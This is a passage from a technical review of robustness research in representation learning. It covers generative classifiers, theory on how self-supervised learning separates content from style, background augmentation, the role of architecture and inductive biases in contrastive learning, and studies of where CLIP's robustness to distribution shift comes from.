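The most direct test of the argument is to train a classifier that has to model everything in the input, as Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) did in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. A generative classifier learns p(*x* | *y*), the probability of the whole input given a label, and chooses the label with the highest p(*x* | *y*) p(*y*). A standard classifier instead learns p(*y* | *x*), the probability of a label given an input.

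For text, Li and colleagues put a label in front of each passage and trained a language model to predict the words after it. To classify a new passage, they tried every label and chose the one that made the words most probable. For images, they trained a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. To classify a photograph, they added noise to it many times, had the model estimate the noise given each label, and chose the label with the smallest error.

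Such a model could resist a misleading background. Suppose that in the training photographs the animal's appearance points to the right label 99% of the time and the background does so 90% of the time, independently of each other within each class. For a cat on a lawn, the appearance favours "cat" by 99 to 1 and the lawn favours "dog" by 9 to 1, so the combined odds are 11 to 1 for "cat". However, the model must correctly represent how the parts of the background depend on each other. If it treated the lawn, the sky and a fence as independent clues, each favouring "dog" by 9 to 1, it would favour "dog" overall by about 7 to 1.

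With unlimited data, a standard classifier could reach the same odds, so any advantage of the generative one would come from what it learns from limited data. Li and colleagues compared the two on five tests of distribution shift, training all the classifiers from scratch. The third column below gives the best result among three methods designed to counter spurious correlations.

| Test | Standard training | Best of three countermeasures | Generative classifier |
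|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (blond or not, with few blond men), worst group | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides), new hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (satellite images), worst region at a later date | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments), worst group | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

Only some of the gains show effective robustness, meaning higher accuracy under distribution shift than ordinary accuracy would predict. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers were also more accurate on ordinary data, and their accuracy under shift was in line with that of standard classifiers once this was taken into account. They had effective robustness on CelebA and CivilComments, and possibly on Camelyon17, where the results were noisy. On CivilComments, however, ordinary accuracy dropped from 90.6% to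 79.8%.

The image models also had 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for the smallest standard network. Size probably doesn't explain the difference, because larger standard networks did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon17, and the generative model was smaller on CivilComments.

To look for the mechanism, Li and colleagues then measured how strongly individual CivilComments comments influenced the weight updates during training. In the standard classifier, the influence of the majority group soon vanished, and that of the minority group faded later. In the generative classifier, the influence of both groups remained strong and grew slightly. The argument from objectives predicts this pattern.

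Another of their experiments counts against the broader argument. They trained a network of the same size to predict the words of a comment and then its label, so that it had to model the input as well as classify it. This network's worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 35.7% for a network that learned only the label and 61.4% for the generative classifier. Learning to model the text didn't help when the network could still use any features to predict the label. A classifier added to a pretrained encoder can also use any of the encoder's features, although in that case pretraining comes first and the two tasks aren't learned together.

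Generative classifiers also have a bias, which Li and colleagues studied in a simplified problem. They gave each example one core feature centred on the right label, one spurious feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and more than a thousand features of pure noise. They then compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis, a classical generative method that fits a bell curve to each class. When the core feature had a standard deviation of 0.15, discriminant analysis put almost no weight on the spurious feature after 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. When they raised the standard deviation to 0.6, discriminant analysis did worse on both ordinary and shifted data. It gives more weight to features that vary little within a class, which helps only if the core feature is one of them.

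All these classifiers need labels, so their success is evidence for modelling the whole input rather than for learning without labels. In a preliminary comparison, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on CelebA after pretraining it on ImageNet. Pretraining improved the network but did not close the gap with these classifiers. However, the pretraining used ImageNet's labels, so the result is weak evidence about self-supervised pretraining.

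### A theorem about content and style

Joint-embedding methods aren't designed to account for the whole input. The best argument for them is that, under certain conditions, they discard exactly what the alterations change. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves this for an idealised setting.

In their model, hidden variables of two kinds determine each image. The content *c* is the same in both views of a pair, while the style *s* may change. A rendering function *f* turns them into an image:

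*x* = *f*(*c*, *s*) and *x*′ = *f*(*c*, *s*′).

Style may depend on content, as it would if black fur were more common in cats than in dogs. Earlier proofs of this type usually assumed that all the hidden variables were independent. The theorem has three conditions:

- The rendering function is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so an image determines its content and style exactly.
- The hidden variables are continuous, with a smooth probability density that is positive almost everywhere. No combination of content and style is impossible.
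- Every style variable has some chance of changing between views, alone or together with others. When a group of variables changes, it can move to any nearby combination of values.

The encoder *g* has as many outputs as there are content variables, each between 0 and 1. It minimises

L = E[ ‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)‖² ] − H( *g*(*x*) ).

The first term makes the two views agree. H, the entropy of the outputs, is highest when they are spread evenly over their range, so subtracting it rules out collapse. InfoNCE behaves like this loss as the number of negatives grows. It is an open question whether the devices that prevent collapse in BYOL and SimSiam do the same.

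von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that any smooth encoder that minimises L computes *h*(*c*), where *h* is an invertible function. This is what recovering the content "up to an invertible mapping" means. If the content is an animal's size and the length of its ears, the two outputs may be a complicated mixture of the two measurements, but one could calculate both measurements from the outputs. Style has no effect on them at all. The mixture could still be a problem for a linear probe, because *h* need not be linear.

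The proof begins by constructing an encoder that recovers the content variables from the image and replaces the first with its percentile, the second with its percentile among images with the same value of the first, and so on. The encoder's outputs are uniformly distributed and identical in both views, which gives the lowest possible loss. Any other encoder that minimises the loss must therefore also have both properties.

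Suppose that such a minimiser depended on a style variable, such as scene brightness. Because the functions are smooth, one of its outputs would rise or fall steadily over some small range of brightness. Under the third condition, brightness has a positive probability of changing within that range between two views. The two views would then sometimes produce different outputs, which contradicts perfect agreement. So the output depends on content alone.

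The last step is to show that no content is lost. With a single content variable, an encoder that gave two different contents the same output would have to rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Its outputs would be concentrated near the turning point, so they couldn't be uniform. For several variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues rely on an earlier result about smooth maps between probability densities.

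Functions of the content have an eigenvalue of exactly 1 under the positive-pair kernel. The new theorem adds a guarantee that the encoder keeps all of the content if it has enough outputs. No change in style, or in how style relates to the label, would affect a classifier built on such an encoder.

But content here means only whatever the alterations leave unchanged. If both the cat and the room survive every crop and colour change, both are content, and the theorem implies that the encoder will represent both. For the pet photographs, the theorem therefore supports the claim that self-supervised encoders keep the animal, but not the claim that they drop the room.

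### What real image alterations do

The theorem held up well in simulations that met its conditions. With five content variables and five style variables, the trained encoder's output explained at least 98% of the variance in content. It explained only 7% of the variance in style when the variables were independent, but 80% when they depended on each other. In the dependent case, much of the style was predictable from the content. Correlated content can also be encoded in fewer outputs, which left the encoder some to use for style.

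For a more realistic test, von Kügelgen and colleagues made a set of computer-generated images called Causal3DIdent. Each image shows a teapot, hare, dragon, cow, armadillo, horse or human head above a coloured floor, lit by a coloured spotlight. The variables depend on each other in known ways. For example, hares tend to match the colours of their surroundings.

They trained ResNet-18 encoders with InfoNCE. To make the views, they either changed the hidden variables and rendered the scene again, or altered the pixels of the finished image, as engineers do with photographs. The table gives a linear classifier's accuracy on the object's class and the share of variance explained for the other variables.

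| How the views differ | Object class | Object hue | Background hue | Spotlight position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New hues, rendered again | 100% | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| New positions, rendered again | 100% | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Colour distortion of pixels | 42% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Rotation of the image | 33% | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| Large crops | 28% | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Small crops | 14% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
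| Small crops and colour distortion | 100% | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

When they changed the hidden variables directly, the encoder always kept the class. With small crops alone, it kept the background hue and almost nothing else, and a classifier did no better than chance on the seven classes. The crops can't have hidden the object, because the same crops combined with colour distortion gave 100% accuracy. The encoder had probably used the colour shortcut that Chen and colleagues suspected, and it didn't learn the shape until colour became unreliable.

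Pixel alterations break the conditions of the theorem in several ways. In Causal3DIdent a colour varies only in hue, but colour distortion mixes the three colour channels in ways that never occur in a rendered scene. The encoder can then treat some by-product of the distortion as content. Rotating the whole image ties changes in the object's position to changes in its rotation, so the style variables can't take all nearby values. Object class also isn't continuous, and real training uses limited data and may stop far from the best solution.

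von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that crops and colour distortion together isolate class as the only content. Their own figures are less clear-cut. The encoder trained on small crops with colour distortion also retained the spotlight's position, which is unrelated to the class. In the simulations, encoders with more outputs than content variables used the extra ones for style, since this raises the entropy. The Causal3DIdent encoders had eight outputs, so something similar may have happened. In practice nobody knows how many content variables a collection of photographs has.

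### Choosing the invariance: backgrounds

If alterations determine what counts as content, a designer who knows which feature is misleading can alter it deliberately. Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021), in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, did this with backgrounds. They started from BYOL, MoCo-v2 and SwAV. MoCo-v2 is a contrastive method that stores negatives from earlier batches. SwAV assigns one view to a cluster and predicts that cluster from the other view.

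Ryali and colleagues trained a detector of prominent objects, without human annotation, to separate objects from backgrounds. They then replaced the background in some views with plain grey or with the background of another photograph. For MoCo-v2 they also tried a stronger version that added a negative showing a different object on the same background as the view to be matched. An encoder that relies on backgrounds gives this negative and the view very similar representations, which the loss penalises.

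They tested the encoders on ImageNet-9, a set of nine broad classes with several modified versions. In the hardest version, each object appears on a background from the next class in the list. A supervised ResNet-50 was 77.2% accurate on these images. With the standard alterations, BYOL reached 77.6%, but SwAV reached only 69.0% and MoCo-v2 67.0%. Learning without labels had therefore not protected these encoders from misleading backgrounds, and longer training didn't reliably help.

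The new alterations greatly improved accuracy on the misleading photographs. MoCo-v2's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 73.0% with grey backgrounds and to 82.2% with the matching negatives. BYOL's rose to 84.0% with random backgrounds, and SwAV's to 74.4%. On the original photographs, MoCo-v2's accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, to 94.2%, so a general improvement is unlikely to explain its 15-point gain on the misleading ones.

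Accuracy also improved on tests with ordinary backgrounds. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose by 0.6 to 1.8 points, and after long training SwAV reached 76.1%, close to the supervised network's 76.4%. With labels for only 1% of the images, a probe on MoCo-v2 improved from 52.0% to 56.0%. On ObjectNet, accuracy rose by about two to four points, though it remained below 25%.

Control experiments suggest that the benefit comes from comparing images. When Ryali and colleagues put grey backgrounds into only one view of each pair, MoCo-v2's ImageNet accuracy was 67.8%, against 67.7% without them. It rose to 69.3% when grey backgrounds also appeared in the other view and among the negatives, where a matching background is misleading. RotNet, which doesn't compare images, gained nothing, and supervised accuracy on ImageNet stayed between 76.4% and 76.6% at moderate strengths of the augmentation.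 These results don't rule out an effect on supervised robustness, because a network can come to depend less on backgrounds without any change in its ordinary accuracy.

This is strong evidence that designers can build an invariance into a representation without labels. But people supplied both the knowledge that backgrounds mislead and the assumption that the prominent object is what matters. A designer who doesn't know about a hospital's staining method can't alter its effect on the training images.

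### When a task needs what the encoder discarded

The main objection to built-in invariance is that features irrelevant to one task can be useful for another. An encoder that ignores backgrounds is a poor choice for recognising landscapes, and one that ignores colour is a poor choice for identifying flowers.

Lee and colleagues pretrained small SimSiam networks with increasingly strong colour distortion and estimated how much information the representations contained about each image's colours. Both this information and the accuracy of linear probes on photographs of flowers and food declined as the distortion grew.

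Their remedy, called AugSelf, adds a second task. A small extra network receives the representations of both views and predicts how the alterations differed, for example how far apart the two crops were or how much brighter one view was. The total loss is

L = L(SimSiam) + λ L(AugSelf),

where λ sets the weight of the extra task. The encoder can't solve this task if it has erased position and colour.

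An encoder can serve both losses because SimSiam and similar methods pass its output through another small network, the projection head, and compare the results. The head can remove colour while the encoder retains it. Later tasks use the encoder without the head, so their representation is less invariant than the one the loss compares. On Causal3DIdent, von Kügelgen and colleagues found that with colour distortion alone, a classifier could identify the object's class with 42% accuracy from the final output and 71% from an earlier layer. Their theorem is about the output that the loss compares, so it doesn't directly cover the layer that engineers use.

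AugSelf raised the accuracy of a small SimSiam network from 59.2% to 72.2% on flowers and from 34.0% to 41.6% on food. A larger network pretrained on 100 ImageNet classes already did well on flowers and improved less, from 88.1% to 90.7%. In this larger setting, SimSiam and MoCo-v2 each improved on 10 of 11 tasks with AugSelf. Supervised pretraining improved on 9, which fits the point that labels encourage invariance too. In a test with five plant diseases and one labelled example of each, AugSelf raised MoCo-v2's accuracy from 65.7% to 71.8%.

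These experiments measured transfer to new tasks rather than resistance to misleading correlations, and the two may conflict. The shape encoder in the worked example with circles and squares was robust because it did not encode colour. But with AugSelf, the labelled data again determine which features the classifier uses.

A more general version of the remedy is equivariance. An encoder is equivariant to an alteration *t* if the alteration changes the representation in a predictable way:

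*g*( *t*(*x*) ) = *T*( *g*(*x*) ),

where *T* depends on the alteration but not on the image. Invariance is the special case in which *T* changes nothing. An equivariant encoder might represent a brighter photograph by shifting the vector along one direction, so a later classifier could either use that direction or ignore it.

Context-dependent symmetries postpone this decision until the model is in use. Along with the image, the model receives a few examples of images before and after an alteration, which show whether the altered property matters for the task. The same model could then use colour to identify flowers and ignore it when sorting shapes. Someone still has to supply the examples, and nobody knows which ones to choose when a spurious correlation has gone unnoticed.

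## The case that the objective alone does not fix what is learned

Several researchers have shown that two encoders with the same loss on the same views can differ noticeably in usefulness, so the self-supervised objective alone doesn't determine the representation. They argue that the architecture, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and the hand-picked views supply much of the prior that others credit to the objective.

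### Equal loss, unequal representations

*Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple counterexample. Each input is a list of 50 numbers, all +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of a weighted sum of the first 10. Each view keeps those 10 numbers and multiplies the other 40 by one random factor between 0 and 1. The views seem well chosen, because they change only the numbers that don't affect the label.

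But shrinking a number doesn't change its sign. An encoder that reads the signs can work out the original input from any view and then assign that input any vector. Views of different inputs never coincide, which Saunshi and colleagues call disjoint augmentations. They prove in three steps that the loss then can't distinguish a useful encoder from a useless one:

- Replacing the vectors of an input's views with their average never raises the loss.
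- After that, exchanging the vectors of two inputs doesn't change the loss. If a cat photo and a dog photo trade vectors, each photo's views still match, and the full set of vectors is the same as before.
- There are far more ways to distribute the vectors among the inputs than a linear probe can undo. With *N* inputs, half in each class, and *d* outputs, some distribution leaves every probe with an error rate of at least 1/2 − O(√(*d* log *N* / *N*)).

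For the cube, with 2⁵⁰ inputs and 20 outputs, this bound is within one millionth of 1/2. The table compares two encoders that exist in theory with three that Saunshi and colleagues trained.

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy of a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 4.939 | 100% |
| Worst case | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
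| Linear encoder | 5.134 | 99.5% |

Among the trained encoders, those with higher loss had higher accuracy. Weight decay barely affected the loss but raised accuracy by 15 points, though Saunshi and colleagues chose its strength to maximize accuracy.

The eigenvalues from the kernel analysis explain why the linear encoder does so well. It can use only weighted sums of the numbers. The first 10 numbers are identical in both views, so their eigenvalue is 1. For each of the others, the correlation between two views with random factors *t* and *t*′ is

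E[*t*] E[*t*′] / E[*t*²] = (1/4) / (1/3) = 0.75.

The linear encoder therefore favours the first 10 numbers. A network that can compute signs has 40 more features with an eigenvalue of 1, along with all their products, and the loss doesn't rank the useful ones above the rest.

### Real photographs and news articles

Views of real photographs are also nearly disjoint. For each class of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes, Saunshi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to identify which of the 5,000 training images a new view came from. It was more than 99.5% accurate with every set of alterations they tried. They also show that with an identification error of 0.5%, the largest eigenvalues are all about 0.99 or higher, as long as there are far fewer of them than photographs, so the loss barely favors any of the corresponding features over the others. However, a much larger collection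 would contain near-duplicates, whose views would overlap more often.

One experiment tested what the architecture contributes by training a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer with SimCLR's loss and plotting accuracy against loss during training. An MLP-Mixer divides an image into patches, as a vision transformer does, but combines them with simpler layers. The three networks behaved much alike when training used all of SimCLR's image alterations, but differed more without random cropping.

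The differences were largest when Saunshi and colleagues overwrote 16 pixels in every view with a code that identified the original photograph. The transformer and the Mixer reached a much lower loss than the ResNet, but their accuracy was close to chance. The ResNet's accuracy hardly changed, although its loss was far from the minimum. The team measured both on new images, so memorising the training set doesn't explain the failures.

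A bad solution also exists for ordinary photographs with the full set of alterations. Saunshi and colleagues found one by slightly changing the ResNet and subtracting each class's average vector before computing the loss. The encoder had a low loss but poor accuracy. Because they used the labels to deliberately produce a bad encoder, the result proves that such encoders exist but not that normal training would find them.

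The pattern also appeared in text. A model that averages word vectors, and so ignores word order, classified news articles into four topics with about 90% accuracy when each view omitted 30% of the words. A transformer achieved a lower loss but failed at the task. When the views were the two halves of an article, both the transformer and a recurrent network failed, but both did well once some views were the full article. Theories based on overlap don't predict this improvement, because adding the unaltered text makes views of different articles less likely to coincide.

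### Clusters that an architecture can express

HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, explain how a limited network can benefit from its limits. Imagine linking every two views that can form a positive pair. The linked views form clusters, and if views are disjoint, every photograph is a cluster of its own. Most networks can't separate that many clusters. HaoChen and Ma prove that an encoder instead recovers the "minimal implementable clusters" of its architecture. These meet two conditions:

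- Some network of this type gives each cluster its own constant output.
- No network of this type can divide a cluster into parts that positive pairs rarely connect.

If the encoder has one output per cluster and all images in a cluster have the same label, a linear probe's mean squared error is at most

(α / β) × P_max / (P_min − α).

Here α is the probability that the two views in a positive pair fall into different clusters, and P_max and P_min are the shares of the data in the largest and smallest clusters. β measures how hard it is for the architecture to split a cluster. Each function the network can compute has a ratio, which is the squared difference in its output within positive pairs divided by the squared difference between random views from the same cluster, and β is the lowest such ratio. With 10 equal clusters, α = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.01. If the encoder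 is unrestricted and different photographs have no views in common, β is zero for any cluster of several photographs, so the bound gives no guarantee.

HaoChen and Ma also analyse a version of the cube in which the label is the sign of one of the first 10 numbers. A linear encoder needs only 10 outputs to solve this task. An unrestricted encoder with as many as 2⁴⁹ outputs, about 560 trillion, could reach the lowest loss and still produce a representation on which no probe beats a constant guess of zero. A one-layer neural network can handle every task that depends on the first 10 numbers, but it needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 outputs. More flexible encoders can serve more tasks, but they need a larger representation, which usually requires more labelled examples.

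A similar result favours convolution when the useful pattern can appear anywhere. Suppose the label depends on a pattern of 4 adjacent numbers somewhere in a list of 1,000. A convolutional network needs 2⁴ = 16 outputs, because it checks for each pattern at every position and adds up the results. A fully connected network needs a separate detector for each position. With fewer than 8,000 outputs, it can reach the lowest loss and still be useless for the task.

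To test whether real networks are limited in this way, HaoChen and Ma trained four networks on CIFAR-10 to find up to 300 uncorrelated features that agree between views. The table gives the average squared disagreement per feature, where 0 means perfect agreement and 2 is the value expected for unrelated views.

| Number of features | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | Wide ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
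| 10 | 0.131 | 0.053 | 0.080 | 0.072 |
| 30 | 0.166 | 0.090 | 0.093 | 0.108 |
| 100 | 0.224 | 0.163 | 0.138 | 0.168 |
| 300 | 0.521 | 0.459 | 0.340 | 0.389 |

Some increase down each column is inevitable because the encoder uses its most stable features first, so the size of the increase is more informative than its presence. If the views here were as easy to identify as those in the test by Saunshi and colleagues, an unrestricted encoder could find 300 features with a disagreement of only about 0.02. The networks did much worse than that, though poor optimisation may be partly responsible.

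### When the views leave something unchanged

Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, study a more demanding goal than classification. They assume that a hidden point on a sphere determines each image, and ask when an encoder recovers these points with all the distances between them intact.

Their answer depends on a "diversity condition", which requires that the views made from almost any image can reach every region of the sphere where images occur. If this holds and the probability of a view falls with distance along a particular bell-shaped curve, every encoder that minimises InfoNCE with unlimited negatives preserves all the distances between points. Standard alterations such as cropping and changing colour violate the condition because they cannot turn a cat into a dog.

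If the views leave some coordinates unchanged, the loss rewards an encoder for distorting the sphere. Let *u* be the fixed part of a hidden point and *v* the part that varies, and suppose an encoder shrinks *v* slightly and rescales the result to length 1. Take a positive pair in which *u* and *v* each have a squared length of 0.5 and the two versions of *v* have a dot product of 0.4. The full dot product is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. After shrinking *v* by 10%, it is

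(0.5 + 0.81 × 0.4) / (0.5 + 0.81 × 0.5) ≈ 0.91.

The pair now agrees better. Shrinking *v* also spreads the vectors less evenly, which raises the loss, but for a small enough change this increase is smaller than the decrease from better agreement. Zaliaduonis and colleagues prove that some distorted encoder therefore always has a lower loss than every distance-preserving one. The theorem applies to the loss with unlimited data, so adding more images with the same kind of views can't fix the problem, though the researchers didn't test this by varying the amount of data.

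In simulations, they transformed points on a sphere in five ways and trained a fully connected network on the results. With diverse views, a linear function of the network's output explained at least 99% of the variance in the hidden points. When they fixed one of the three coordinates, this share fell to between 5% and 25% for four of the transformations and to 72% for the fifth. With 10 coordinates and a linear transformation, fixing one coordinate reduced the share from 97% to 2%.

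For four of the five transformations, they then used encoders designed to undo the transformation. These encoders recovered 88% to 100% of the variance from the restricted views. In the simplest case, the designed encoder had a loss of 6.06 and recovered 99%, while the fully connected network had a lower loss of 5.71 but recovered 6%. Changing the loss helped less. The fully connected network recovered 60% to 65% when the negatives shared the anchor's fixed coordinate.

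Violating the diversity condition harms classification less than these scores suggest. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that the encoder keeps whatever the alterations leave unchanged, though perhaps in a scrambled form that a linear score can miss. The designed encoders also had an advantage over any network for photographs, because Zaliaduonis and colleagues knew exactly how their data arose.

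An experiment on CIFAR-10 compared a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and a fully connected network, each with about 11 million parameters. The views were made with all the standard alterations, crops alone, or everything except crops. In every setting, a linear probe was most accurate on the ResNet and least accurate on the fully connected network. Each network did best with the full set of alterations. The gap between the ResNet and the fully connected network was moderate with the full set and much wider without crops.

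The ranking alone is weak evidence, since these networks would probably rank the same way if trained on labels. The widening gap is stronger evidence, and it agrees with what Saunshi and colleagues found when they removed cropping. Architecture seems to matter more when the views supply less of the prior.

### Feature suppression

Feature suppression means learning one predictive feature and ignoring others that are equally available. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2021) defines an encoder as suppressing a feature if the distribution of the encoder's output vectors is the same whatever value the feature takes, and as distinguishing the feature if different values never lead to the same vector.

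They prove that both kinds of encoder can reach the minimum InfoNCE loss. The proof assumes unlimited negatives, views that never coincide, and independent features that are each spread evenly over a sphere. To reach the minimum in this setting, an encoder only has to give positive pairs identical vectors and spread its vectors evenly over the sphere. An encoder that outputs only colour does both, and so does one that outputs only shape.

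This weakens the argument that contrastive learning must capture many features to find a partner among thousands of candidates. A single finely graded feature, such as the exact shade of a wall, could be enough.

Robinson and colleagues then trained 33 encoders on images that combine one of 10 colours, 10 shapes and 10 textures. Encoders with a lower loss tended to be better for predicting colour but worse for predicting shape and texture. Among seven encoders trained on photographs with handwritten digits pasted on top, those with a lower loss tended to be better for recognising the digits but worse for recognising the objects behind them.

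The choice of negatives affects which features an encoder suppresses. The encoder can rule out negatives by colour alone if they differ from the anchor in colour, so negatives of the same colour force it to use other features. Robinson and colleagues emphasised negatives similar to the anchor, either by lowering the temperature or by sampling them more often. Both methods improved the encoder's representation of shape and texture but worsened its representation of colour.

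A second theorem explains why colour got worse. If the positive pair and all the negatives always share a feature, every encoder that minimises the loss suppresses that feature. Suppose each line-up contains either only indoor photographs or only outdoor ones. The encoder then minimises the loss by spreading the indoor vectors over the whole sphere and doing the same with the outdoor ones, so you can no longer tell from a vector whether the photograph was taken indoors or outdoors. Ryali and colleagues used this effect when they added negatives with matching backgrounds.

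To avoid this trade-off, Robinson and colleagues proposed implicit feature modification. It makes the comparison harder by moving the partner's vector away from the anchor and the negatives' vectors towards it, each by a distance ε. If *p* is the anchor's dot product with its partner and *n*ᵢ its dot product with the *i*-th negative, the modified loss is

L = −log [ exp((*p* − ε)/τ) / ( exp((*p* − ε)/τ) + Σᵢ exp((*n*ᵢ + ε)/τ) ) ].

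If the partner has a dot product of 0.9, the one negative has 0.5, and the temperature is 0.1, the model gives the partner a probability of 98% and has little left to learn from this comparison. With ε = 0.1, the probability falls to 88% and the loss is seven times as high. This is meant to make the encoder learn other features, because it can no longer rely fully on the ones it already uses. The change is equivalent to counting every negative exp(2ε/τ) times, which is about 7.4 here.

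Training on the average of the original and modified losses improved prediction of colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures Robinson and colleagues tried. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of MoCo-v2 from 80.4% to 81.1%. For lung scans, the share of variance explained in one measure of breathing rose from 0.57 to 0.62. The method encourages an encoder to use more features, but it provides no way to tell which will remain reliable after a shift.

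Image alterations may also work for a reason other than teaching invariance. *Feature Dropout* (2022) argues that they may help by suppressing easy features, which pushes the encoder to learn harder ones. If so, an alteration could be useful even if it sometimes destroys a feature that a later task needs.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues' experiments with rendered objects fit both explanations. With small crops, their encoder learned to recognise the objects only when the researchers also distorted the colours, which fits the idea that colour had been suppressing shape. But the encoder also almost entirely stopped representing the background's hue, as the invariance explanation predicts.

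### Can a theory of views account for the network?

These counterexamples refute the claim that the views and the loss value are enough to predict performance, but not the kernel analysis, which researchers can restrict to the functions a network can compute. Saunshi and colleagues do this for encoders that are linear in a fixed set of features. On the cube, when the label is one of the first 10 numbers, they prove that a linear encoder's error rate is at most 320 times the gap between its spectral contrastive loss and the lowest loss any linear encoder can reach. A gap below about 0.00016 therefore guarantees an error below 5%.

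Such a theory still leaves out much of real training. HaoChen and Ma's analysis requires the number of outputs to match the number of features the architecture can implement. With more outputs, the encoder may miss some useful features. Their theory also doesn't cover the optimiser, although weight decay made a large difference on the cube even when the architecture and loss function stayed the same.

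Designers can also add missing prior knowledge explicitly. Kernel-based contrastive learning, proposed in 2022, uses a kernel that measures how similar two images are according to outside information, such as known attributes. Two photographs of cats can then count as related even if no alteration would turn one into the other. This addresses the proof about exchanged vectors, because giving a cat's vector to a dog would now separate images that the kernel treats as similar. But someone has to know which attributes matter, so the method supports the view that people supply much of the prior.

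### What to expect when only the architecture changes

Suppose engineers train a convolutional network, a vision transformer and a fully connected network on the same altered views of the same photographs until all three reach the same contrastive loss. If the objective supplies most of the prior, linear probes on the three networks should perform similarly. If the architecture supplies much of it, the probes' performance should differ considerably when the alterations are weak and only slightly when they are strong. In that case, switching between joint-embedding losses within one network should also have a smaller effect than changing the architecture.

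The experiments in this section measured performance on familiar kinds of data, so any conclusion about robustness is still a prediction. The architecture should matter most for out-of-support shifts, because the loss doesn't constrain an encoder's output on inputs that never occur in training. On the cube, the best linear encoder with 10 outputs gives the last 40 numbers a weight of zero, so it would ignore them even if they became five times as large, which never happens in training. A more flexible network might ignore them only within the range seen in training.

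## The case that robustness comes from the training data

Whether a shift is out of support depends on the training set. A painting of a cat is a new kind of input for a model trained only on photographs, but a model trained on images from across the web has probably seen many painted animals. The strict version of the data view is that pretrained models withstand a shift because their training data already covered the new conditions, regardless of the training objective. A weaker version is that models trained on large or varied datasets learn features that also work in conditions the data didn't include.

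The debate began with CLIP, which OpenAI trained in 2021 on 400 million images with their captions. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy when tested on ImageNet-V2 instead of ImageNet, while CLIP lost 6. But CLIP differed from those models in its data, its loss and its use of language, so it was unclear which of these made it more robust.

### Varying data, language and loss separately

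In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its distribution, the captions, the text prompts used at test time, and the contrastive loss. They ruled out size because, as Miller and colleagues had found, more data of the same kind only moves a model along the line relating accuracy on the original distribution to accuracy under shift.

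To isolate the effect of the captions, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained a CLIP model on the photographs with this text, and ordinary classifiers on the same photographs with class labels. A classifier trained on all the photographs was far more accurate on ImageNet than CLIP (48.7% against 31.5%), so the fairest comparison is with classifiers trained on fewer photographs.

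| Model | Share of photographs | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 30% | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| CLIP | 100% | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Classifier | 40% | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |

CLIP did slightly better than expected on ObjectNet and slightly worse on the other shifted sets, so captions gave it no general advantage. Starting from OpenAI's text encoder, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy to 35.6%, but the model stayed on the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy on the shifted sets.

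The prompts didn't explain the robustness either. In more than a hundred trials, some prompts seemed to raise effective robustness, but only because they made CLIP less accurate. Mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses had the same effect.

To examine the role of the loss, Fang and colleagues tested networks pretrained on ImageNet with SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, and found little or no effective robustness in any of them. This is direct evidence against the idea that these joint-embedding objectives produce robustness to natural shifts. Masked autoencoders were still much less robust than CLIP, but they did somewhat better than the other networks, and Fang and colleagues leave the reason open.

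The remaining explanation was the distribution of the images. CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million captioned Flickr photographs, are more robust than ImageNet models. Fang and colleagues took a SimCLR encoder pretrained on these photographs without their captions and fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 1.7 million whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets. CLIP, trained on all the photographs and captions, reached 37.9% and 19.9%. Two very different objectives produced about the same robustness from the same photographs.

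This is good evidence that a model can have CLIP's robustness without learning from language. It doesn't rule out a contribution from SimCLR, because the natural control, a classifier trained from scratch on the 1.7 million photographs, reached only 5.7% accuracy on ImageNet after 20 passes through them, too low for a useful comparison. The baseline, ImageNet accuracy, is also open to Shi and colleagues' objection.

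A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called it an open question whether CLIP's robustness came from its loss, its data or its captions.

### Removing the images that resemble the test

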